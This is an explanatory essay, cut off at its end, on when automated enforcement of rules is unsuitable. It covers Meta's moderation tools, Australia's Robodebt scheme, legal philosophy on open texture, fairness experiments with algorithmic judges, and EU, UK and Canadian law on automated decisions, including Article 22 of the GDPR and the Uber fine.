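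The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if it runs the same information through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review of borderline cases. This matters most where one violation is enough for a ban, because someone can then lose their account through a single automated mistake. The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, by region and language. That would help outsiders find suspicious patterns, but finding out which bans were wrong would still require checking them individually.

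The Board has cautiously welcomed Meta's plans for language models. Writing for the Board in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, say the plans could mean fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

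The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on 1 October 2026 with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asks how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders should test and audit the systems. It has had early access to Meta's new system and will use what it learned in industry-wide guidance, which it has not yet published. Because that access is confidential, other researchers may be unable to check the Board's conclusions about accuracy unless Meta releases the data.

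### Robodebt, a tool that applied the wrong rule

The classifier that removed the breast cancer post misapplied Meta's policy, which allowed the picture, so a better tool would have left it up. In another of the Board's cases, Meta removed a comment that called a critic of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny a "cowardly bot". The Board thought the removal might be consistent with a strict reading of the bullying rule, but found that it ignored the context and restricted speech too much. A tool that followed the rule's text more accurately would still remove the comment.

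Australia's Robodebt scheme is a much larger example of a tool that did what its designers intended and still produced wrong decisions. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The government wanted to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, which often involved jobs they had left years earlier. When someone didn't reply or couldn't find their payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

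Australian law based these payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging annual income could produce a debt that the person did not owe. In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is unemployed for the first half of the year, correctly reports no income and receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her tax record shows $20,800 for the year.

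- Averaged income: $20,800 / 26 = $800 a fortnight
- Benefit the system thinks she was due: $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: ($500 − $150) × 13 = $4,550

She owes nothing, even though the arithmetic is correct. Averaging is reliable for people whose earnings are steady all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Removing staff allowed the scheme to raise debts on a huge scale, but an official who averaged the income by hand would have reached the same unlawful result.

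An accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, was satisfied that the system calculated debts accurately from the information the department held. The woman's $4,550 debt is correct under the department's formula, but it is a false positive when checked against her payslips and the law.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. A person could win one while the system kept sending the same kind of demand to everyone else. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher forum, but it kept averaging, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

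In November 2019, the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish her debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet didn't make clear that the scheme would use averaging or need a change in the law. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

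The Commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to challenge them, and open the underlying rules and algorithms to independent experts. An expert who saw the instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have compared it with the law without examining any debts. The Hansons' case is harder to assess. Meta told them which policy they had supposedly broken, but outsiders can't tell whether a tool misread their business or correctly followed an instruction that was too broad.

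## When is automation unsuitable even if the tool is accurate?

Robodebt's formula broke the law, and Meta's software has removed posts that Meta's rules allowed. People can object to both because they gave wrong answers. Suppose instead that a tool gave the same verdict as a panel of careful, well-informed people in every case that came before a restaurant, a platform or a benefits office. If an objection still applies to this tool, more training data or a larger model will not resolve it.

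### Cases that nobody foresaw

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller disagreed about a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Hart (1958) wrote in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* that the rule plainly covers a car, but that it is doubtful whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He later called this open texture, meaning that general words have clear uses but leave room for doubt about cases the rule's author never had in mind.

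Even if a tool has judged every past case correctly, its record doesn't establish how doubtful cases should be decided. For example, tool A might enforce the park rule by excluding anything with a motor, while tool B excludes anything that weighs more than 100 kilograms.

| | Tool A (motor) | Tool B (over 100 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Past case: car | Exclude | Exclude |
| Past case: bicycle | Allow | Allow |
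| Past case: pram | Allow | Allow |
| New case: electric scooter | Exclude | Allow |
| New case: horse-drawn carriage | Allow | Exclude |

Both tools match the panel on every past case but disagree about the scooter, and nothing in the record shows which is right. The panel would have to decide whether quiet paths matter more than easy travel, which it may never have considered.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a military truck that some residents want to put in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck is in perfect working order and anyone would call it a vehicle, but Fuller thought that nobody could say whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. This is a problem for a tool that passes cases to people when its score is uncertain, because it might rate the truck 99% likely to be a vehicle and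 so never pass the case on.

According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart's main answer to critics who stress such uncertainty was that most laws are clear in most of their applications. For example, the park keeper will turn away thousands of cars before anyone proposes a memorial. Models can also extend a rule to less typical objects. Posner and Saran cite work in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether things such as bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles under the park rule. Its answers were reasonably close to people's.

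Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, is less optimistic about clear cases. Players of an online game get the park rule and some instructions for interpreting it, yet they disagree about what it bans, even though Luu didn't find the questions especially tricky. But the game has only a small set of questions, so it can't show how often real visitors would bring something the rule doesn't clearly allow or ban. Open texture is a good reason to let people reopen a tool's decisions, but not to have them judge every car.

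### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programmers can automate even a speed limit, which only requires comparing two numbers, in very different ways. In 2013 a team that included the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the computer scientist Gregory Conti gave 52 programmers the speeds a sensor recorded in a car during an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to issue tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

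The programmers had the same speeds but had to make legal choices that the limit left open. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) gives some of them, such as whether consecutive readings above the limit are one offence or many. Suppose a driver exceeds the limit by 3 mph on three stretches of road, for 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and the sensor takes a reading every second. Four plausible programs would give four different results:

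- One ticket per reading above the limit: 90 tickets
- One ticket per stretch: 3 tickets
- One ticket per journey: 1 ticket
- A ticket only for driving more than 5 mph over the limit: no tickets

Past cases might not help anyone choose between these four programs. An officer with a speed gun typically takes one reading and writes one ticket. If a panel had reviewed a thousand such stops, all of drivers well over the limit, each program would match the panel's decision in every case.

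Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers warned that someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide such details. The researchers also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron similarly argued that programmers who translate government policy into code can change it, and so make new rules without the public procedures that officials must normally follow. Robodebt's division by 26 also changed the law's test, although officials rather than programmers chose that calculation.

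The best reply is that an authorised body can make these choices before anyone writes the code. The researchers themselves recommended that a committee set the standards and that outsiders be able to examine the code. A published tolerance of 5 mph is arguably more legitimate than letting a hundred officers each apply their own.

This reply works well for a speed limit, but less well when a platform writes "no harassment" and a language model supplies the details. Nobody can look up a line of code that sets the model's boundary for harassment. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the displacement of interpretive authority, because the power to decide what a term means moves from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy the model. A platform can recover some of that power by testing the model on borderline posts and adding the platform's own answers to the policy.

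### Catching every violation

In 2013, Washington, D.C., issued over 580,000 speeding tickets by camera, compared with roughly 80,000 tickets from police officers, according to *Speeding into the Future*. Newer cameras also check for other violations. Nott's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a system that, according to its maker, can detect phone use and unfastened seat belts.

A fine has a different effect when the authorities catch everyone. Suppose lawmakers set a $200 fine when police caught one speeding driver in a hundred. Each act of speeding then cost a driver $2 on average. If cameras catch every act, the average cost rises to $200, even though lawmakers never voted for an increase. They would have to cut the fine to $2 to keep the average penalty the same.

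Van Doren's *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* gives the example of a Maryland highway with a 55 mph limit, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. Cameras would end what Van Doren calls "optimal hypocrisy", in which enforcement is limited but the strict law itself satisfies the activists who demanded it.

*Man vs. Machine* by Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023), which Van Doren reviews, tested the use of smart meters to enforce the city's water-saving rules in Fresno, California. Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17%, but complaints rose about twelvefold and the city cancelled the programme.

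*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) applies the objection to tools designed to be accurate, such as DNA matching and searches of phone location data. These tools can withhold a person's identity from the police until it is very likely that the person committed the crime. The article argues that they endanger society because they "detect crime too well".

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, treat inefficiency as a safeguard, because lawmakers wrote many laws assuming that officials would be lenient. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one of these should preserve human effort in the others. They also argue that people need room to break unjust laws, as Martin Luther King and Gandhi did. Hartzog told the 2013 conference that perfect prevention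 would be worse than perfect enforcement. A driver who faces a speeding ticket can still choose to speed and accept the penalty, but a platform that blocks a post before anyone sees it comes closer to prevention.

Supporters of complete enforcement can reply that lawmakers should change a bad law openly, for example by raising a 55 mph limit that is too low. Leniency also doesn't reach everyone equally. American police officers can reduce a fine by recording a slower speed than they measured, and nobody voted on who should get that reduction. Supporters of cameras argue that cameras would reduce racial disparities in traffic stops. The reply is strong wherever leniency follows a pattern, because lawmakers can write that pattern into the rule.

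Mercy is harder to write as a rule. The imaginary tool would copy the panel's leniency, so if the panel always let a lonely regular bring his old spaniel into the restaurant, the tool would too. But predictable leniency becomes part of the rule, as when drivers who expect a 5 mph tolerance treat 5 mph over the limit as the real limit. Mercy in a fuller sense means accepting that a verdict is correct and still setting it aside for a reason particular to the case.

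Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that conscience rarely matters, but that a case which looks routine can suddenly require it. Thomas (2024) suggests that the state has an obligation not to enforce its own law, even where the law is just and enforcement is affordable, though other reasons can outweigh that obligation. If that is right, an agency that automates every step of enforcement must still give someone the power to stop it.

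### Reasons, a hearing and someone who answers

Even if the verdict is correct, a diner whom the restaurant turns away may want to hear the reason, argue with it, and know who is responsible. In later work, Fuller described adjudication as a process in which the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that such procedures show respect by treating people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) discuss both accounts in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. They observe that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms on Fuller's account.

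Citron is concerned about systems that end someone's welfare benefits or keep them off a flight without telling them enough to defend themselves. Hartzog and colleagues add that people using software can accuse thousands of others with almost no effort, while each person accused has to spend time on a rebuttal.

Part of this objection is about accuracy, because a hearing, like an appeal, can bring out facts the tool didn't have. But a tool could also collect those facts, so needing them doesn't by itself require a human judge.

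Paar (2026) argues that AI and human judging differ in kind and that AI cannot provide the reasoned justifications that judging requires. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner makes the more limited claim that models produce plausible legal arguments, but it is unclear whether those arguments led to their decisions. He also points out that human judges' public justifications differ from how they decide, so a litigant can't be sure of getting a judge's real reasons either.

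The fullest reply is Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which considers accuracy, participation, reason-giving and the wider social effects of machine decisions, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right to have a person decide. Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. The imaginary tool might therefore satisfy Huq but not Citron.

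Huq's argument doesn't refute a narrower demand that somebody be able to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. That person doesn't have to make every decision, just as a restaurant manager can be responsible for a smoke alarm without personally checking for smoke. When Meta told Camille Hanson that she couldn't ask for another review, she had no such person to turn to, and this would have been a fair complaint even if the ban had been correct.

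### Do people find automated judges fair?

In the first of two experiments, Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a story in which John Smith sought a refund for a camera, bail before a drug trial or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and was always refused. Versions of the story differed in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

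| Change to the story | Effect in first experiment | Effect in second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, an algorithm that gave John a hearing and clear reasoning scored about the same as a judge who gave him neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", because the hearing and reasoning together roughly made up for using an algorithm. A court could use such an algorithm for cases that now get no hearing because judges' time is too expensive.

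People may still value a hearing less when the judge is an algorithm. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human judge and 0.13 for an algorithm; in the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined difference of about 0.17 points fell just short. So the experiments show that people see some value in a hearing before an algorithm, but not that they value it as much as one before a human judge.

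The researchers also found no significant difference between the three stories, and they take this as a sign that people don't object more when the stakes are higher. But the estimated gap was 0.35 points for the refund and 0.56 for the sentence, and the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

The story described the judge and the algorithm as equally expert, but participants still thought the algorithm would be right less often. The researchers estimate that beliefs about accuracy explain 29% of the fairness gap, beliefs about thoroughness 27%, beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he could voice his arguments 2%. The researchers suggest that the gap could shrink or even reverse as algorithms are shown to perform well. But by the same estimates, about 70% of the gap would remain if people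 thought the algorithm was as accurate as a judge. These percentages depend on statistical assumptions that the researchers say nobody can verify.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed, but later research has found the same gap. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, but rated decisions by a person and an AI together about as fair as human ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, and found that algorithm-based decisions got the lowest fairness scores. Different beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference.

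Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about cases in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. Human review closed the fairness gap between human and robot courts completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. According to NJB's summary of an earlier version, which has the same title, the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with.

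Even minimal human review closed the gap in fairness ratings. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Fairness ratings are also limited evidence of whether automation is suitable, since a brief look from a judge can raise them without changing any decision.

People may also want an algorithm to decide and then dislike its decision. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, but participants rated people's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and what they considered a fair division. This suggests that who decides matters less when people can compare the outcome with their own idea of fairness.

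### People adapt to the tool

A tool that was accurate on past cases can become less accurate once people try to evade it, because the people in those cases weren't trying to. Suppose a tool catches all 100 insults that a forum receives each week. After a month, some posters have switched to an emoji that the tool doesn't recognise, and it misses 30 of the 100. Its recall is now 70%, although the software and the rule haven't changed. CyberWell describes a real example, the juice box emoji.

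Automation makes it easy to keep rewording a banned post until a version gets past the tool. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 versions will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A human moderator would probably notice the same person posting version after version, but a tool that judges each post alone would not.

Honest users also change what they post. A breast cancer charity that has had several photographs removed may stop posting such photographs even after the platform fixes its classifier. The photographs it doesn't post never enter the data, so no accuracy test will count them as mistakes.

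The objection that users will learn to evade an automated tool is strongest when nobody maintains the tool. Developers can update it, human moderators also face evasion, and a language model that understands context may detect a new code word sooner than a keyword list. But evasion also makes it harder to give reasons for decisions, because evaders can learn what to change from any explanation detailed enough to help an honest user. Hartzog and colleagues value some unpredictability in enforcement, but a platform that wants it has to give up some of the consistency for which it bought the tool.

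### Problems with no technical solution

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences, with little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. He gave winning at noughts and crosses against a perfect player as an example of a problem with no technical solution. Better play can't beat such an opponent, so the player can win only by changing what "winning" means, for instance by drugging the opponent.

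In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), urban planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a related kind of problem, which they called "wicked". People disagree about what the problem is, and each description suggests a different solution. For example, people who see poverty as a lack of income may propose giving money, while those who see it as a lack of skills may propose training. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, so no test can show that the problem is solved.

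In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "solutionism trap", the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Developers who start with a tool and ask how to improve it never consider whether to build it. The researchers think this is a particular risk when people still disagree about what fairness means.

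If someone on a forum of 1,000 members that bans hate speech posts that a certain religion is barbaric, 550 members might call the post hate speech because it demeans believers, while 450 call it legitimate criticism of ideas. A perfect tool would predict this split, but someone would still have to choose how many members must object before the forum removes the post.

The members also disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think the forum is driving believers away, and others think it suppresses criticism. A developer could train a tool to reduce either the number of believers who leave or the number of critical posts that moderators remove, but choosing between them means taking a side in that disagreement.

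According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a tool that fixes one meaning for a vague term may also force a group into a dispute that its members had avoided. Vague terms can keep a group united, because people can all oppose hate speech without agreeing on exactly what it covers.

The claim that some problems have no technical solution seems right about this dispute, but tools could still help with parts of it. A tool could remove the spam and explicit threats that both sides want gone. Software could also let believers hide posts about their religion, so that the forum wouldn't have to make one decision for everyone. Hiding a post would spare believers offence, but it wouldn't stop the post from persuading other people to shun them. It would also be a defeat for members who think nobody should publish such a post. The filter makes a compromise easier, but members still have to accept it.

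Hardin's remedy for overused pastures was to impose restrictions that most of the people affected had agreed to. The forum could likewise vote on whether its ban covers attacks on beliefs. Members who lost the vote may still think the rule is wrong, but a tool that enforces it would at least be applying the community's decision.

### The case for automating anyway

The human alternative is usually worse than the panel of careful people. Most decisions on a large platform would go to a tired reviewer with a few seconds for each, and most benefit claimants will never meet a judge. Even federal judges can be unreliable. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges in the car accident case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, write that the debate about AI in criminal justice has made the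 limits of human judgement clearer.

Human bias is also harder to detect. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by Chen and colleagues, points out that nobody can reliably test a judge by presenting the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a Black one. The same test takes minutes with software. Hartzog and colleagues, who want to preserve inefficiency, accept that automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce abuses of discretion. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh concludes that we should ask whether AI judges are at least as fair as human ones. Most of the objections above look weaker by that standard, because human officers also make choices that nobody authorised and human judges also hide their reasons.

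Large platforms have too many posts for people to check them all. A moderator who spends 10 seconds on each post and works seven hours a day can check 2,520 posts. Bluesky users published about 3.7 million public posts a day in the period that Majumdar and colleagues studied, so checking them all would take nearly 1,500 moderators a day. If Meta's users produce 300 billion pieces of content a quarter, Meta would need 1.3 million moderators a day.

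If a platform had people check only what users report, a threat would stay up until somebody reported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in April 2020 that the automated moderation platforms were adopting during the pandemic should be temporary. Six years later, two of its staff members, York and McSherry (2026), accepted in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it would remain.

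The cost of human review justifies automating most decisions, but not all of them. Suppose 10,000 people a day contest a permanent ban, and each case takes a reviewer half an hour. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 700 reviewers. That would be expensive, but a company that can't afford 1.3 million moderators may well be able to afford 700. Cost is therefore a good reason to let a tool handle spam, but a much weaker reason to let it close someone's business account without human review.

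### Which decisions are unsuitable?

The objections apply to some decisions much more than to others. The table compares four:

- A rule that every post must contain a full web link rather than a shortened one.
- A ban on slurs, applied to a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed.
- A permanent ban from a platform.
- A benefit sanction, which is a cut in someone's payments for breaking a condition such as attending an appointment.

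The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and a particular platform or agency might have reasons to change some of them.

| Feature that counts against automation | Link-format rule | Reclaimed slur | Permanent account ban | Benefit sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases are likely | No | Yes, because usage changes | Yes | Yes, because lives vary |
| People dispute the norm or who may apply it | Hardly | Yes, including who may say the word | Sometimes | Often, over what counts as a good excuse |
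| Complete enforcement would change the rule's effect | No | Yes, it could silence the group that the rule protects | Yes, if one violation is enough | Yes, one missed appointment could cost someone the rent |
| The deciding fact is often missing from the record | No | Yes, who is speaking and to whom | Yes, such as whether someone hacked the account | Yes, such as an illness |
| A mistake is serious or hard to undo | No, the user can post again | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
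| People gain by gaming the tool | Very little | Yes, by posing as group members | Yes, by disguising violations | Sometimes |
| Reasonable use of a tool | Decide automatically and say how to fix the post | Find posts for people who know the community | Suspend the account in an emergency, then pass the case to a person | Send reminders and collect evidence for a person who decides |

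## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and does human review work?

In the European Union, a company generally may not let software by itself close an account that someone needs to earn a living. A welfare agency there may not let software by itself refuse someone a benefit unless an exception applies. These limits apply no matter how accurate the software is. Other laws require a person to be involved only after a complaint, or only where a decision has serious effects. All these laws depend on that person being able to spot a bad decision, and the evidence that people can is mixed.

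### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects.

A decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on every case. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person affected never objects.

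A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or contracts, such as the loss of a social benefit. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are refusing an online credit application and recruiting staff without human intervention. Removing the diner's post about the parrot probably isn't significant enough, but deleting the accounts on which Camille Hanson and her husband ran their business probably is. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to the social network X, whose software had made it harder to find an account that Danny Mekić used for work.

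Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

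Organisations must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that considers this information a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court, and can't use it as a reason not to answer.

### Scores that other people rely on

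SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 might not have covered either company, because SCHUFA only produced the score and a bank employee decided on the loan. The bank also usually couldn't have explained the score.

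The ruling matters for rule enforcement because organisations often buy their tools from outside suppliers. Suppose a company sells universities software that gives each exam candidate a cheating score, and one university fails 98 of the 100 students who score above 0.9. By the court's reasoning, the software company may be making automated decisions about those students, even though a lecturer signs every form.

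### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). The case began when 171 drivers in France went to a human rights group, which complained to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

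*Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, describes how Uber deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when their customer ratings were low. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. They were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything from the platform.

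According to TechSpot, the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Intent is hard to infer from trip data. A driver who cancels because a passenger is drunk may look much like one who never meant to turn up, and a human reviewer could tell them apart by talking briefly with the driver.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* points out that the GDPR allows a company to score drivers and to deactivate them. Uber broke the law by letting a score lead to something as serious as deactivation without a person reviewing the case. The authority didn't need to show that any of the drivers were innocent. It also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how the automated decisions worked. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, and the authority accepts that it has stopped.

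Uber has appealed. It called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also said that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the system affected. The authority hasn't published a total. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's annual turnover, below the 4% maximum.

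Having human reviewers might not have been enough. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a court case in which four other Uber drivers challenged deactivations for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

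### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package contains one text on AI and one on data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the AI text is already law, while the data text, which contains the Article 22 changes, was still waiting for negotiations in October 2026.

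AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The change is partly one of wording. The Commission's text lists when such decisions are allowed, but the conditions are still a contract, a law or explicit consent.

The larger change is to the contract exception, which covers only decisions that are "necessary". At present, a driver can argue that Uber didn't need to automate its fraud checks because an employee could have done them equally well. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, the new text would have strengthened Uber's position in the four drivers' case. The institute works for trade unions, so it isn't neutral, but PPC Land interprets the change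 the same way.

The Commission also wants to give companies more grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for instance when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. This might affect drivers as much as the change to Article 22, since other Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's systems treated them.

The governments of the member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have rejected the Article 22 change early. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text no longer included it. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Reports on that position by White (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026)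 cover personal data, AI training and cookies, and neither mentions a change to Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, and Rudl expects it to agree on a position in February 2027. The two institutions and the Commission can negotiate a final text only after that, and those talks could bring back the Commission's version of Article 22. The existing article applies until a new law takes effect.

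### A person for complaints

Platforms can't have someone check every post before removing it, and the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require them to. Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain free of charge about a decision to remove a post, make it less visible or suspend an account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt from these rules.

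This duty covers ordinary posts that would never meet the GDPR's test of a significant effect, but it protects only the few people who complain.

The Act also doesn't make clear how much the staff must do. "Supervision" could mean that a person reads each complaint, or that a team oversees software that drafts the answers and checks a few of them. The Act's introduction refers to "human review" where platforms use automated means, which supports the first reading. The second would let a platform reject thousands of complaints a day that nobody had read. The Hansons ran their business from Portugal, so they should have had this right when they appealed to Meta, but the published accounts don't show whether anyone read their appeal.

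### Britain and Canada

Britain has moved away from the EU's default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so rubber-stamping one shouldn't count as human involvement in Britain either.

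For most decisions, a person in Britain gets a human reviewer by asking for one, but many people won't know to ask. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal agencies since 2019, requires more human involvement when a decision could do more harm. Before using a tool, an agency fills in a questionnaire whose score places the tool at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little impact whose effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. The tool may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

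| | Decisions covered | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies, and then usually on request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Platforms' answers to complaints about moderation | After a complaint |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
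| Canada's directive | Administrative decisions by federal agencies | Before the decision at Levels III and IV |

The Canadian approach has the advantage of covering tools that only assist an official, so an agency can't avoid it by having someone sign off on the tool's decisions. Its weakness is that the agency answers the questionnaire itself. An official could rate a benefit cut as brief and reversible because the agency can repay the money, even though the person might lose their flat in the meantime and repayment wouldn't get it back.

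### Do reviewers catch a tool's mistakes?

All four laws rely on the human reviewer to notice when the tool is wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there are good reasons not to.

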